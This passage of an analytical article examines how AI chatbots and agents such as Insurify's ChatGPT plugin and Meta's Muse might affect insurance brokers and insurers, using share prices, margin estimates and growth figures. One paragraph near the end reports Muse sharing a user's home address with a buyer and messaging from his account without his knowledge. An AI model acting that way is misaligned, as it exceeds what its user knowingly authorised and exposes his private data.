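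Vullierme sells software that connects insurers to chatbots, so he gains if insurers believe him. On the other side, Shields works for an investment bank that specialises in financial companies, and Farah Ismail, who told Divine that personal lines would feel the effects first, works for WTW. Chen and Palazola sell research to investors and have less obvious reasons to favour either view. Insurify's Giorgos Zacharia said the market's reaction was possibly an "overreaction". As a founder, he might like to be seen as a threat to Marsh, but Insurify also depends on the goodwill of insurers, many of which sell through brokers.

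Klauber and colleagues make the most detailed case for brokers. Their firm, William Blair, states in the study that it expects to receive or seek investment banking work from all five brokers covered, so it has an interest in staying on good terms with them. The analysts were replying to a blog post by Sequoia, a venture capital firm that profits when start-ups displace older companies. Sequoia had described broking as little more than shopping around insurers and filling in forms, and placed it among the trades AI could most easily take over.

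The analysts' best argument is that a large broker knows more about the market than any one client does. The furniture maker sees only its own renewal each year. A large broker sees hundreds, so it knows which insurers are cutting back on coastal property and how much cover similar manufacturers buy. If the furniture maker bought alone, using a chatbot that worked only from the company's files, it would not have this information. The advantage is weaker against a new broker with many clients, which could build up the same knowledge, and an AI company that handled thousands of renewals might do so quickly.

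Several start-ups are trying to compete with established brokers. Harper, which uses AI to serve small businesses, raised $47 million in February 2026. WithCoverage, which charges clients a flat fee instead of taking commissions from insurers, raised $42 million in January. But investors have overvalued such companies before. Newfront, Next Insurance and Vouch were all sold to larger companies for less than their peak valuations.

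On negotiation, the analysts point out that an insurer selling directly can offer only its own policies. A company that pays $500,000 a year for property, liability, cyber and other cover needs competing offers for each. Vullierme's AI agent could ask several insurers for quotes, but many may not want to answer, because requesting quotes through an agent takes almost no effort and most of the requests will never lead to sales. Vullierme himself said that AI agents may already be ringing insurers' call centres undetected and driving up the number of quotes per sale. Insurers that want fewer idle enquiries have a reason to keep dealing with brokers, who usually bring them serious buyers.

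Vullierme's argument is weaker on insurance claims. If an insurer refuses to pay $10 million after a factory fire, a broker can use its knowledge of the policy and its relationship with the insurer to challenge the decision. His account of two AI agents arranging a policy includes no equivalent. The furniture maker could perhaps hire a lawyer or claims specialist when it needed one, but it would lose the influence of a broker that places hundreds of other policies with the same insurer.

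### Small businesses

A florist with one shop needs little of this help. She might buy a standard policy covering her stock, her premises and injuries to customers. If the premium is $2,000, an intermediary keeping 13% earns $260, which pays for very little advice. Klauber and colleagues reject most predictions of the broker's decline, but they agree that AI has a better chance here because the risks are relatively simple and the policies standardised.

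Some of these sales already happen without a broker. Next Insurance, now part of the reinsurer Munich Re, has a chatbot on its website that sells commercial policies directly, according to Bank of America's report.

Conning, which manages insurers' investments and researches the industry, put the US small commercial insurance market at $158 billion in *Small Commercial Competition Intensifies as Insurers Extend Reach* (2026). If intermediaries kept 13% of that, the same rate as Gallagher's US retail business, they would earn about $20 billion a year. Conning does not expect all small commercial business to move online. Recamara (2026) reported from the same study, in *Micro accounts emerge as growth target*, that insurers see the smallest businesses as a source of growth, while agents remain central to placing complex risks.

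In October, a Conning analyst suggested that AI shopping tools could threaten the simplest small-business accounts. But the analyst also found that owners were surprisingly reluctant to give up human advice (Snape, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming for personal lines. Is small commercial next?*). Gallagher's chief executive had also described this reluctance, but the point is more persuasive from Conning, which does not sell these owners insurance.

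Owners who are reluctant to buy from AI still consult it. In *Small business insurance buyers now arrive pre-briefed by AI chatbots* (Davis, 2026), Jeff Kroeger of Insureon, an online insurance agency for small businesses, described how visitors sent by AI tools were changing his agents' work. These customers still reached an agent, but they had already done some research. An agent who earns $260 from the florist might welcome that because the florist would need less explanation, but she might also have seen cheaper offers.

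The rating agency Moody's thought AI would disrupt the retail distribution of property and casualty insurance (which includes home, car and most business cover) faster than any other part of financial services. Recamara (2026), in *Moody's*, reported in August that in the agency's main scenario, most firms had 12 to 18 months to adapt. British commercial brokers are also becoming more concerned, according to Insurance Age's *AI a growing competitive threat to UK commercial brokers, survey reveals* (2026).

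However, Lucas (2026), in *The broker is not going anywhere*, reported that independent insurance agents handled 87.7% of US commercial premiums in 2025. That figure is reassuring for companies like the furniture maker's broker, but thousands of shops like the florist's could start buying direct before it changed noticeably, because her $2,000 counts for only a thousandth as much as the furniture maker's $2 million.

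### Who would keep the savings from AI?

AI could also make brokers more profitable by doing office work such as checking policies and sending invoices. Shields told Divine that the benefit to brokers from faster work "far exceeds" the loss of the few customers likely to buy without an insurance agent. Klauber and colleagues tried to measure that benefit by dividing the costs of five large brokers into three groups and estimating how much AI could save in each, after paying for the AI itself.

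| Type of work | Cost, share of revenue | Saving on that cost | Gain in profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning and advising clients | 28% | 1–5% | 0.3–1.4 points |
| Placing policies, servicing and claims help | 30% | 10–15% | 3.0–4.5 points |
| Administration | 13% | 15–20% | 1.9–2.5 points |
| Total | 71% | | 5.2–8.4 points |

The average operating margin would rise from about 30% to 35–38% within five to ten years. One passage of the study gives the saving on administration as 12.5–17.5% instead, which would lower the total by only about a third of a percentage point.

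The savings are much smaller than some of the brokers' own examples suggest. Aon says it cut the turnaround time for a policy check from 48 hours to 30 minutes, but turnaround time is not the same as the hours staff spend on the check, and AI costs money to run. Klauber and colleagues also expect brokers to keep many junior jobs because those jobs train future client advisers. They therefore predict slower hiring more than large job cuts.

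Their estimates are not independent of the industry's. Gallagher's finance chief, Doug Howell, expected savings of about 5% in sales, 10 to 15% in client service and 20 to 30% in administration over the next few years. Applied to the cost shares in the table, those savings would add 7 to 10 percentage points to the margin. Howell said the company would reinvest some of the savings, and MarketBeat reported that he had called similar estimates educated guesses in March.

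To estimate overhead, the analysts take a company's costs and subtract an assumed 20 to 25% of revenue for the cost of the people who bring in business. They also forecast each broker's margins. The forecasts for 2030 include everything that affects profit, such as acquisitions and insurance prices, so AI would account for only part of each gain.

| Broker | Overhead, share of 2025 revenue | Operating margin, 2025 | Forecast margin, 2030 | Gain |
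|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aon | 46% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 4.4 points |
| Gallagher | 45% | 31.1% | 35.6% | 4.5 points |
| Marsh | 52% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 3.0 points |
| WTW | 51% | 25.2% | 28.2% | 3.0 points |
| Brown & Brown | 41% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 1.0 point |

The companies with the highest overheads don't have the largest forecast gains. Aon and Gallagher have spent years moving office work into shared centres with common systems, where the same AI tool can serve many teams. Brown & Brown leaves more to its local offices and would have to connect them first. Marsh and WTW earn much of their revenue from consulting, which the analysts expect to be harder to automate than insurance paperwork. Palazola thought consulting was the work AI threatened most. If both are right, AI may take some of the consulting business without making the rest much cheaper to run.

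All these gains depend on brokers keeping what they save. On the furniture maker's account, the broker earns $200,000 and spends $140,000. If AI adds five points to the margin, costs fall by $10,000 and profit rises from $60,000 to $70,000. But if the client finds out and negotiates a 5% discount, revenue also falls by $10,000 and profit returns to $60,000, even though the margin has risen from 30% to 31.6%.

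Klauber and colleagues doubt that clients will get such discounts. In their example, a company paying its broker $800,000 would not end a ten-year relationship to save $50,000 and risk gaps in its cover. Brokers keep more than 90% of their clients each year, which supports this. Yet $50,000 is about 6% of the fee, as much as the broker might gain from AI. The client could also get that discount without leaving. It may only need a credible offer from a rival, and AI makes offers easier to collect. Ismail told Divine that a company might one day send its account to 12 brokers at every renewal.

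Insurers might also demand a share. In April 2026 Chubb, a large commercial insurer, called the cost of intermediaries "excessive" and said AI could help reduce it over time. The analysts replied that commissions had stayed roughly flat as a share of premiums for 20 years, despite better technology and many similar complaints. No insurer is large enough to force commissions down alone, and in a soft market insurers compete for the business brokers bring.

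The five companies' average margin rose from about 23% in 2016 to 30% in 2025, so clients and insurers did not take all the earlier savings. But rising premiums and interest rates helped margins for part of that period. With insurance prices now falling, clients will look harder at what they pay.

### How can a 1% exposure move a share price by 12%?

Gallagher's shares fell almost 10% on 9 February, more than the loss of all $200 million of its exposed revenue would justify. If costs fell in proportion to revenue, profit would drop by about 1.4%. Even if costs didn't fall at all, Gallagher would lose $200 million of its operating profit of about $4.3 billion, or just under 5%. Investors must have expected AI to take more than the exposed revenue, or demanded a lower price for the risk that it might.

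A simple formula shows how little their expectations had to change:

price = cash flow ÷ (r − g)

Here cash flow is the money a company will produce for shareholders next year, r is the annual return they require, and g is the rate at which the cash flow will grow forever. If r is 8% and g is 4%, each dollar of next year's cash flow is worth 1 ÷ 0.04, or $25. A 12% fall, about the size of WTW's, reduces this to $22. The formula gives $22 when r − g is 4.55%, so if r is still 8%, g has fallen from 4% to 3.45%.

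These rates are only illustrative, but 4% is close to the average organic growth of 3.9% that Klauber and colleagues forecast for the five brokers in 2027. Sustaining that rate forever would be difficult. The table shows how other changes in expectations would affect the same $25, including the two-point cut in growth that Bank of America described.

| What investors expect | Value of $1 of next year's cash flow | Fall in price |
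|---|---|---|
| 4% growth for ever | $25.00 | None |
| An immediate loss of 1.4% of cash flow, then 4% growth | $24.64 | 1.4% |
| 3.45% growth for ever | $22.00 | 12% |
| 2% growth for eight years, then 4% | $21.94 | 12% |
| A 36% chance of 2% growth for ever, otherwise 4% | $22.00 | 12% |
| 4% growth for ten years, then 2% for ever | $19.29 | 23% |
| 2% growth for ever, starting now | $16.67 | 33% |

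The price is so sensitive because, at these rates, 69% of the value comes from cash flow more than ten years away. An investor who agreed with Vullierme that AI would be able to replace brokers in ten years should therefore have sold in February 2026, even if she expected brokers to lose no commissions before 2036. The app could have changed her expectations for the years after 2036 even if it took no clients from WTW.

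She should also have considered the savings. If a broker's margin rose from 30% to 35% and it kept the whole gain, its operating profit would be about 17% higher. Assuming cash flow rose in step with profit, that would add 17% to the share price if the gain came at once, or 11% if it came only after ten years. The first would offset all of a 12% fall, and the second most of it. AI could therefore raise or lower a broker's value, depending largely on whether clients obtain those discounts.

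The formula translates a price into the expectations that would justify it, but it cannot show that the lower price was correct. Several different expectations fit the same fall. If investors had kept the same view of growth but become more nervous, and so required a return of 8.55% instead of 8%, the price would also have dropped by 12%. By late June, according to Klauber and colleagues, analysts' forecasts of brokers' earnings had hardly changed, while the price investors would pay for those earnings had fallen sharply. One would expect this whether investors had learned something about the 2030s or had only become more nervous.

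A 5% fall in the share price would have implied perpetual growth of 3.8%, and a 20% fall would have implied 3%. Nobody in February 2026 could forecast a broker's growth over several decades accurately enough to choose between the two rates.

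## What has become of insurance shopping by chat since February?

In August 2026, Insurify replaced its first ChatGPT app with what it now calls a plugin. The plugin gives drivers real quotes in the conversation, where the first app gave estimates. The driver answers a few questions about herself, her car and the cover she wants, and the plugin shows her prices, cover and payment schedules. She can ask how much cover she needs or how soon she will get her insurance ID card, and choose a quote.

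The purchase still seems to happen outside ChatGPT. Insurify says the driver either goes to the insurer's website or buys through Insurify's own agency, depending on the insurer. The company mentions no payment inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI's April rules allowed apps to sell only physical goods. Insurify calls the quotes real-time and personalised but does not call them bindable, so an insurer may still change the price after checking the driver's record.

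Even so, the new version gives real-time quotes in the chat, which Insurify had left out of the first app because of privacy and security concerns. Insurify now describes the quotes as secure but doesn't explain in its announcement how it dealt with those concerns. The plugin is no easier to find than the February app was. A driver has to install it from ChatGPT's directory and begin the request with "@Insurify".

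At launch, the plugin worked in Arizona, Kentucky, Missouri, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Mexico, Ohio, Rhode Island, Utah, Vermont and Wisconsin. About 47 million people live in these 11 states, roughly a seventh of the US population. The plugin did not work in California, Texas, Florida or New York, the four most populous states. Insurify planned to reach more than 40 states by the end of 2026, which meant adding at least 30 in under five months. It does not appear to have announced any new states by early December.

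### What do Insurify's growth figures show?

When Insurify released the new version, it reported that traffic from ChatGPT had grown by 151% in the six months after the February launch, and that revenue from those visits had grown by 212%. Revenue per visitor therefore rose by about 24%, perhaps because a larger share of visitors were ready to buy.

These percentages are hard to interpret because Insurify did not give a starting point. Growth of 151% could mean a rise from 1,000 visits to 2,510, or from 100,000 to 251,000. Insurify also left out the number of policies sold, the revenue in dollars and the period it used for comparison. Traffic from ChatGPT may include people who followed an ordinary link in an answer and never opened the app.

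Another of its figures is more useful because it covers Insurify's whole business. Insurify reported that 0.15% of new customers in the first half of 2025 said they had found the company by chatting with ChatGPT or another AI tool. A year later, the share was 5.7%.

The increase cannot all be attributed to the app. Insurify gave no figure for the second half of 2025, so much of the growth could have come before February. The 5.7% also depends on customers' memories, and some of them might have found Insurify through a search engine without ChatGPT. All the figures predate the August version, so they don't reflect any effect of real-time quotes on purchases.

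In March, Insurify's co-chief executive Snejina Zacharia called the February news "a tiny announcement". By August, the company was saying the same app had "disrupted the insurance market". The published figures fit Zacharia's description better. They suggest that chat had become a noticeable source of customers for one online insurance agent, but they include no evidence that the large brokers had lost customers.

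### Later apps and AI agents

Nsure, an online marketplace for home and car insurance in Florida, has launched a ChatGPT app for home insurance. According to Coverager's *Nsure launches ChatGPT app for home insurance quotes*, customers fill in a single form and receive quotes and policy comparisons from several insurers in the chat, then continue to Nsure's website to buy. But when Coverager tried the app, it got no quotes, only the names of some participating insurers, including Lemonade and Stillwater. This is a reason to be careful with companies' descriptions of their own products, although one failed attempt doesn't prove that the app never works.

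Allstate, one of the largest US home and car insurers, is planning its own personal AI assistant for customers. *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (Hemenway, 2026) reported in November that the company's chief executive, Tom Wilson, had revealed the plan. The assistant could make Allstate easier to deal with, but it would be a poor substitute for a comparison service because Allstate would have little reason to let it search for a cheaper rival.

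Insurify is also moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. When it appointed Jake Bouvrie its first chief AI officer, it said it planned to launch a "fully agentic" shopping service later in 2026. In October, Insurify (2026) announced that it was joining Sierra, which builds AI agents for customer service, and other technology companies to work on AI insurance shopping.

Drivers can ask a chatbot about insurance without using any of these products. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell gave a popular chatbot a series of prompts about shopping for a car policy, including one with enough detail to produce an answer that a buyer could act on. They wanted to explore grey areas in AI regulation. In *Insurance Conversations with a Robot*, they describe the test as unscientific, and they removed company names and links from the chatbot's answers before publishing them. A chatbot that names insurers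 and links to them can influence a purchase even if no licensed insurance agent has built an app for it.

### How many people shop for insurance with AI?

There is little independent evidence about insurance shopping by chat, and most of it doesn't measure that directly. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, put visits to Nsure's website at about 364,000 between February and April 2026, according to Coverager. This is the site's total traffic, so it doesn't show how many visitors came from ChatGPT.

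A survey by the research company J.D. Power suggests that people may be shopping less for personal insurance. Wells (2026), in *Is Shopping Personal Lines Finally Slowing Down?*, linked the survey's findings to slower rises in insurance rates. Many drivers look for a new insurer only when their premium jumps, so slower price rises could outweigh the effect of a more convenient way to shop. The people who still shop may be using chatbots more, so the survey doesn't rule out a shift towards AI.

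There is even less evidence about small businesses. Insureon describes customers who consult AI first but doesn't say how many do.

Downloads of Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta released on 8 September, give some idea of the general interest in such tools. Muse had more than 902,000 downloads in its first six days, according to 鲍's *Agent“重塑”服务业！Muse重燃“恐慌”，金融股“躺枪”*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. By 29 September the total had reached 2.8 million, according to the research firm Bernstein. 金融界's *Meta(META.US)Muse爆火引发金融业担忧* (2026), also on a Chinese financial site, summarised Bernstein's report and listed insurance comparison among the tasks people were giving Muse. Even if all the downloads were American, they would amount to only about one for every 100 adults, and many of those users would never have asked about insurance.

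### Muse and the share falls of 22 September

Muse carries out tasks for users, such as booking a restaurant, filling in forms or cancelling a subscription. It connects to services such as Gmail and the booking site OpenTable, and Meta had also arranged partnerships with PayPal and with Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* reported on 22 September that Muse was top of Apple's App Store, with ChatGPT second.

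Meta's shares rose 11% on Monday 21 September. On Tuesday, investors sold shares in companies whose customers might use Muse to find something cheaper. Shares in financial companies, a gym chain and a travel site fell, while the S&P 500 hardly moved. The table combines figures from Reuters' *Financial stocks fall with AI and flattening yield curve in focus* (2026) and 金融界's *Meta(META.US)Muse掀起“AI颠覆交易” 金融、保险、旅游股集体下挫* (2026).

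| Share or index | Business | Change on 22 September |
|---|---|---|
| Planet Fitness | Gyms | −9.5% |
| Charles Schwab | Stockbroking and wealth management | −6.1% |
| Allstate | Home and car insurance | −5.5% |
| Ameriprise | Wealth management | −4.4% |
| S&P 500 bank index | Banks | −3% |
| Goldman Sachs basket | Companies that rely on customer inertia | −2.6% |
| Booking Holdings | Online travel | −2.55% |
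| S&P 500 Financial index | Banks, insurers and other financial companies | −2% |

Goldman Sachs had put together a basket of shares in companies that benefit when customers don't bother to switch. It included the insurers Allstate and Progressive, the phone companies AT&T and T-Mobile, Netflix, and the travel sites Expedia and Booking. On Tuesday the basket had its largest fall since February, and it had lost more than 7% in six trading days.

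鲍 reported that analysts considered the sell-off much broader and more severe than similar episodes earlier in the year. It was broad, but some individual falls were smaller than in February. Schwab fell further on 10 February, and all six large insurance brokers lost more on 9 February than Allstate did in September.

The falls may also have had causes other than AI. Reuters pointed to the bond market, where the gap between two-year and ten-year interest rates had narrowed to its lowest since March 2025. Banks tend to borrow for shorter periods than they lend, so a smaller gap can reduce their profits. Investors were also worried about delays to share offerings by companies connected with AI data centres. These concerns help explain the fall in bank shares, but they have little to do with gyms or car insurance.

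Storms may have caused some of Allstate's 5.5% loss, but Muse better explains why the stock fell along with Booking and Planet Fitness. StockStory's *Primerica, Progressive, Allstate, and Trupanion Shares Are Falling* (2026) attributed the insurers' falls to the severe-weather season. That explanation doesn't fit the day very well, because Allstate had published its August losses the week before, and Primerica, whose shares fell by 2.8%, sells life insurance, which hailstorms barely affect. Still, investors had good reason to worry about the weather. Allstate had estimated its catastrophe losses for July and August at $1.43 billion before tax, and Hemenway's *Allstate Q3 Net Income Drops About 45% on Higher Catastrophe Losses* (2026) later reported that its third-quarter profit was nearly 45% lower than a year earlier.

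Macrae Sykes, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Reuters that the selling looked like "another sell-without-regard reaction". But Rhys Williams, chief strategist at Wayve Capital Management, considered Muse clearly bad for such companies and expected AI agents, then still a novelty, to be common within two years. Bernstein thought that Muse might be a turning point and that competitors would soon follow, but it called the doomsday predictions for financial companies too simple.

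### Why did investors now worry about insurers?

Investors feared in February that AI would take over the brokers' work, but in September they feared that it would make customers less loyal, which mainly threatens insurers that sell to households. If drivers who renew out of habit could tell an AI agent to compare prices first, their insurers could no longer count on keeping them.

Losing a few such customers can cost an insurer a lot of profit. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 drivers at $1,500 a year and makes $75 on each policy. If AI agents find cheaper policies elsewhere for 10,000 of them, the insurer loses a tenth of its profit. State rules generally stop it from offering a discount only to the drivers who are about to leave. If it cut all its rates by 3% to keep them, it would lose $45 a policy, or 60% of its profit.

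More switching would not hurt all insurers equally, because some would gain the drivers that others lost. An insurer with low costs might even welcome it. But if many more customers compared prices, most insurers would have to compete harder, as life insurers did when comparison sites appeared in the 1990s.

The large insurance brokers have less to fear from this change. The furniture maker's broker already asks several insurers for offers when the company's policies run out, so the insurers can't rely on the company to renew without looking elsewhere. The broker itself benefits from inertia, because companies rarely change brokers. But Muse was an assistant for personal errands, and nobody was using it to choose a broker for a company with two factories and 30 vans.

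The news reports fit this reasoning. Neither Reuters nor 金融界 mentioned a fall at Marsh, Aon or any other large insurance broker on 22 September, and none of the Goldman basket members that 金融界 listed was one. The "brokers" that fell that day were stockbrokers such as Schwab. Insurance brokers' shares may still have fallen, but a repeat of February's falls of 7 to 12% would probably have made the news. In October, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen still favoured insurance brokers despite fears about AI, according to *Brokers favored as P&C pricing splits along property-casualty lines* (Rosanes, 2026).

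### Insurify blocks Muse

On 23 September, the day after the shares fell, Insurify (2026) announced that it had blocked Muse from its comparison site. Fielding (2026) reported on 21 September in *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* that Amazon had barred Muse from shopping on its website, calling it a safety risk. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Muse from the site, but Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026).

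Insurify complained that Muse showed only the price of insurers' quotes and omitted limits (the most an insurer will pay on a claim), deductibles (the part of a loss the customer pays), discounts, eligibility and disclosures (Hemenway, 2026, *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*). "A quote without its context is not a fair comparison," Giorgos Zacharia said.

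He has a point. If one policy costs $90 a month with a $500 deductible and another costs $75 a month with a $2,000 deductible, a list sorted by price would put the second policy first, despite its higher deductible.

| Cost to the driver over a year | $90 a month, $500 deductible | $75 a month, $2,000 deductible |
|---|---|---|
| No accident | $1,080 | $900 |
| One accident with $3,000 of damage to her car | $1,580 | $2,900 |

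The second policy saves the driver $180 a year but costs her $1,500 more after such an accident. It is the better choice only if she expects to claim less than about once every eight years and could afford the $2,000, so she can't choose by monthly price alone.

Insurify said it would work with Meta on a version of Muse that met its standards for privacy, security and informed choice. A spokesperson added that the company had no exclusive relationship with ChatGPT and that its standards applied "to any agent, not just Muse".

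The ChatGPT plugin gives Insurify much more control than Muse did. Insurify runs the server behind the plugin, so it decides what information to send to ChatGPT and can include the deductible with every price. When an AI agent visits a website for a user, it can copy or leave out anything on the page. The company that built the agent, or the user who instructs it, decides what appears in the final list.

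### Open comparison or controlled access?

Insurify has a financial reason to want that control. A driver could use Muse to collect prices from Insurify and then buy directly from the cheapest insurer, leaving Insurify without a commission. If Meta could get prices this way, it could also build a rival comparison service without making its own agreements with insurers. Insurify plans to offer its own agentic shopping service, which gives it another reason to keep competitors out.

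Insurify's complaint about missing deductibles may still be right. But the description of Muse's lists comes from Insurify, and Meta might be able to fix how Muse displays quotes. A user could also ask Muse to include the deductible and the limits, which a complete block prevents.

The main advantage of an independent AI agent for drivers is that it could check several comparison sites, as well as the websites of insurers that avoid them, and put all the results in one list. Users of Google Compare were limited to the insurers on that site. If each site can refuse the agent entry, the list will have gaps, and the driver may not know which cheaper policies are missing.

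She can't assume Meta would be neutral either. 金融界 reported that Mandeep Singh and William Tong, analysts at Bloomberg's research arm, expected that Muse might come to act like a toll booth, earning money from the transactions that pass through it. If insurers paid Meta for customers, Meta would have much the same conflict of interest as a comparison site that earns commission. Customers might also find the conflict harder to notice, since they would think of Muse as their own assistant.

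Privacy is another concern. *AI Agents' Access to Personal Information Raises Privacy Concerns* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, who makes online videos in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address without Robb's knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying that he was there. Meta told Robb that permissions he had granted had allowed Muse to share the address.

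An accurate insurance quote requires personal information, so Insurify is right to want safeguards before an AI agent collects quotes for someone. Rules about what the agent must show and how it must protect that person's data would be more convincing coming from state regulators, because Insurify is deciding for itself which competitors to let in.

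## How have the brokers fared since?

WTW's shares fell a good deal further after the initial drop, but by early November 2026 they were almost back to their price before Insurify's announcement. Most of the large brokers kept growing during the year even though insurance was getting cheaper, and none appears to have reported losing clients to an AI tool.

### Did the share prices recover?

Broker shares showed little sign of recovery in the spring. On 17 April all six brokers closed below their 6 February prices, according to Divine, while the S&P 500 had gained 2.8%. MarshBerry found that its broker index had lost 14.9% in the year to 30 April, while the S&P 500 had risen 5.3%. On 11 February, Alpert had put the sector's loss for the year at more than 15%. If the two figures cover similar companies, the brokers as a group had regained almost nothing in eleven weeks.

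Between April and June, WTW bought 1,733,574 of its own shares for $450 million, or about $260 each, according to its *Current Report* (2026). That is well below even the closing price on 9 February. The table's August price comes from Estrada's *Willis Towers Watson’s Q2 Earnings Beat Came With a $625 Million Catch* (2026), and its November price comes from InTickers' *Willis Towers Watson Public Limited Company (WTW) Stock Analysis*. Both sources are stock-picking websites, so these prices are only a rough guide.

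| Date in 2026 | WTW share price | Change since 6 February |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | $330.04 | |
| 9 February | $290.09 | −12.1% |
| 12 February | $282.98 | −14.3% |
| April to June, average price WTW paid | About $260 | −21% |
| Early August | $336 | +1.8% |
| Around 2 November | $325.71 | −1.3% |

AI may not explain the low price in the spring. In October, Rosanes (2026), in *WTW’s broking arm recovers to 5% organic growth after Q1 stumble*, wrote that the first quarter had "wiped 12% off" WTW's share price. This could mean the fall of 9 February, but more probably means a second drop after WTW reported weak first-quarter growth. A 12% drop from $290 gives $255, close to what WTW was then paying for its own shares. In that case, weak growth would have given investors a reason to sell other than AI.

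Robinson claimed on 20 April, on the website of the University of Wisconsin's business school, that the brokers had begun a steady recovery within weeks and that this confirmed the value of their judgement. The claim was wrong at the time, or at best premature. The article gives no prices. All six brokers were still below their 6 February close on 17 April, and the broker index was still well down on 30 April.

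WTW's later rise fits the claim better, but it doesn't prove that investors were wrong in February. The company's adjusted earnings per share, which exclude items such as acquisition costs, were 18% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but its share price in November was 1% lower than in early February. Investors were therefore probably paying less for each dollar of WTW's earnings than before the fall, although they would already have expected some of the growth.

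Buybacks also helped. WTW's adjusted profit rose by 11% in the second quarter, but its adjusted earnings per share rose by 17% because it had about 6% fewer shares. At the end of July, WTW promised large savings from AI, which may have attracted investors who still thought it would lose some clients to AI. By November, it was too early to tell whether investors who sold in February because of what AI might do in the 2030s were right.

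WTW's results don't reliably show how the other five brokers have fared either. In late June, Klauber and colleagues found that investors were still paying much less than before for each dollar of brokers' earnings.

### Growth in a soft market

The table shows organic growth, as each company defines it, at five of the brokers. The figures for the first two quarters come from MarshBerry's *Q2 2026 Earnings Wrap-up*.

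| Broker | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aon | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Gallagher | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Marsh | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| WTW | 3% | 5% | 5%, risk and broking division only |
| Brown & Brown | 0% | −0.7% | 1.2% |

Intelligent Insurer's *Aon posts ‘strong’ 6% organic revenue growth in Q3* reported that Aon had the fastest growth of the five in the third quarter. Recamara (2026), in *Gallagher’s 5% organic growth looks modest*, suggested that Gallagher's figure looked better next to its competitors' results. Gallagher grew much faster than Brown & Brown, but at the same rate as Marsh and more slowly than Aon.

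WTW's 5% growth in the third quarter covers only the division that includes its insurance broking. Rosanes called it a recovery, which is true compared with the first quarter, but it was a slowdown from 7% in the second. The division grew by 4% over the first half of the year, so it must have grown by only about 1% in the first quarter.

Brown & Brown's −0.7% for the second quarter excludes contingent commissions from insurers. With them, the company grew by 0.7%. If the 1.2% third-quarter growth reported in Intelligent Insurer's *Brown & Brown organic revenue grows 1.2% as Q3 margin narrows* also includes them, growth improved by only 0.5 percentage points.

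Growth at Ryan Specialty, the wholesale broker, slowed from 11.8% in the first quarter to 6.7% in the second. The company had earlier lowered its growth forecast for the year from high to mid single digits, expecting insurance prices to fall by 25 to 35% for the property most exposed to catastrophes. It later said growth would probably finish towards the top of the new range.

Falling prices affected all these companies. Commercial insurance rates fell by 5% worldwide in the third quarter, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Commercial rates fell 5% in Q3. Broker growth matched it. Not evenly*. Commissions made up about 58% of Gallagher's revenue in 2025, so if the premiums behind all of them fell by 5%, its revenue would fall by roughly 2.9%. To still report 5% growth, Gallagher would need other sources, such as new clients, existing clients buying more cover, and fees, to add about 8% to its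 revenue.

The same calculation for Brown & Brown, which earns about two thirds of its revenue from ordinary commissions, gives a loss of 3.3%. That is barely more than Gallagher's, so an average fall in prices can't explain why Brown & Brown grew so much more slowly. Its clients' prices may have fallen more than the average. For the second quarter, the company blamed lower prices for catastrophe-exposed property insurance and weaker revenue from a specialty pharmacy business, which is unrelated to insurance prices.

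Marsh reported 5% underlying growth in the third quarter even though its reinsurance revenue fell, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Marsh posts 5% underlying growth as reinsurance revenue falls*.

Rosanes reported that new business and demand from data centres had replaced rising prices as the brokers' main sources of growth. AI was therefore creating work for the brokers as well as threatening it. A single data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars. Insuring one includes deciding how much a damaged AI chip is worth after two years of use, and how several insurers can share a risk too large for any one of them. Lenders financing the project may need their own policies. According to Divine, Marsh set up a group to advise on such projects. WTW told investors that its digital infrastructure business was growing strongly.

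### Have clients left for AI?

Organic growth alone doesn't show whether a broker is losing clients to AI, because it combines lost clients, new clients and changes in price. A broker could lose a few clients to AI every month and still grow by 5%.

WTW reported "strong client retention globally" in corporate broking for the second quarter, but gave no percentage. Its net income fell by 30% in that quarter because it had gained from an unusual tax item a year earlier and was now paying the costs of buying Newfront, a broker built on its own technology, rather than because it had lost clients.

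Brokers attributed their weak growth in the first half of 2026 to insurance prices, competition and particular lines of business. In MarshBerry's accounts of their results, no company blamed clients who had moved to a chatbot. The legal notice attached to WTW's results does list the company's ability to compete with AI from new or existing competitors among the uncertainties in its forecasts (WTW, 2026). Companies include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is not evidence that AI competition has begun to hurt.

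The brokers' results are good evidence against many clients leaving for AI in 2026, but they don't rule out small losses. Only about 1% of Gallagher's revenue comes from business that the company considered more exposed to AI. If a tenth of that business disappeared in a year, revenue would fall by about 0.1%, which is too little to show up in a growth rate rounded to the nearest percentage point.

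Any loss of customers to apps like Insurify's should show up first in personal lines. The Baldwin Group, a smaller listed broker, has a division called Main Street Insurance Solutions that sells to households and small businesses. Its organic revenue fell by about 5% in the first quarter, then grew by 4% in the second, while revenue at the division that advises larger businesses fell by 2%. If customers were leaving for apps, Main Street would probably have done worse than the other division that quarter. But these figures cover one company over a few months, and they don't show how much faster Main Street might have grown without AI.

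Less encouragingly, commissions fell in the second quarter at WTW's marketplace for individuals, where retired Americans choose health cover. WTW did not give a reason, and a change in the health insurance market could explain the fall as easily as AI.

Consulting, the work that Palazola of Bloomberg thought most at risk from AI, also held up. Marsh's consulting revenue rose by 10% in the second quarter and its insurance revenue by 4%, though both figures include acquisitions and currency movements. WTW's health, wealth and career division grew by 4% organically. Its business advising on pay and careers did not grow, which WTW attributed to the conflict in the Middle East. Estrada reports that WTW's project work there fell by nearly half.

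### What executives told investors

AI came up often when the brokers presented their first-quarter results. Carl Hess, WTW's chief executive, said that "AI can inform decisions, but it does not negotiate with carriers" or argue a client's case over a claim. Other executives said much the same about large companies with complicated risks.

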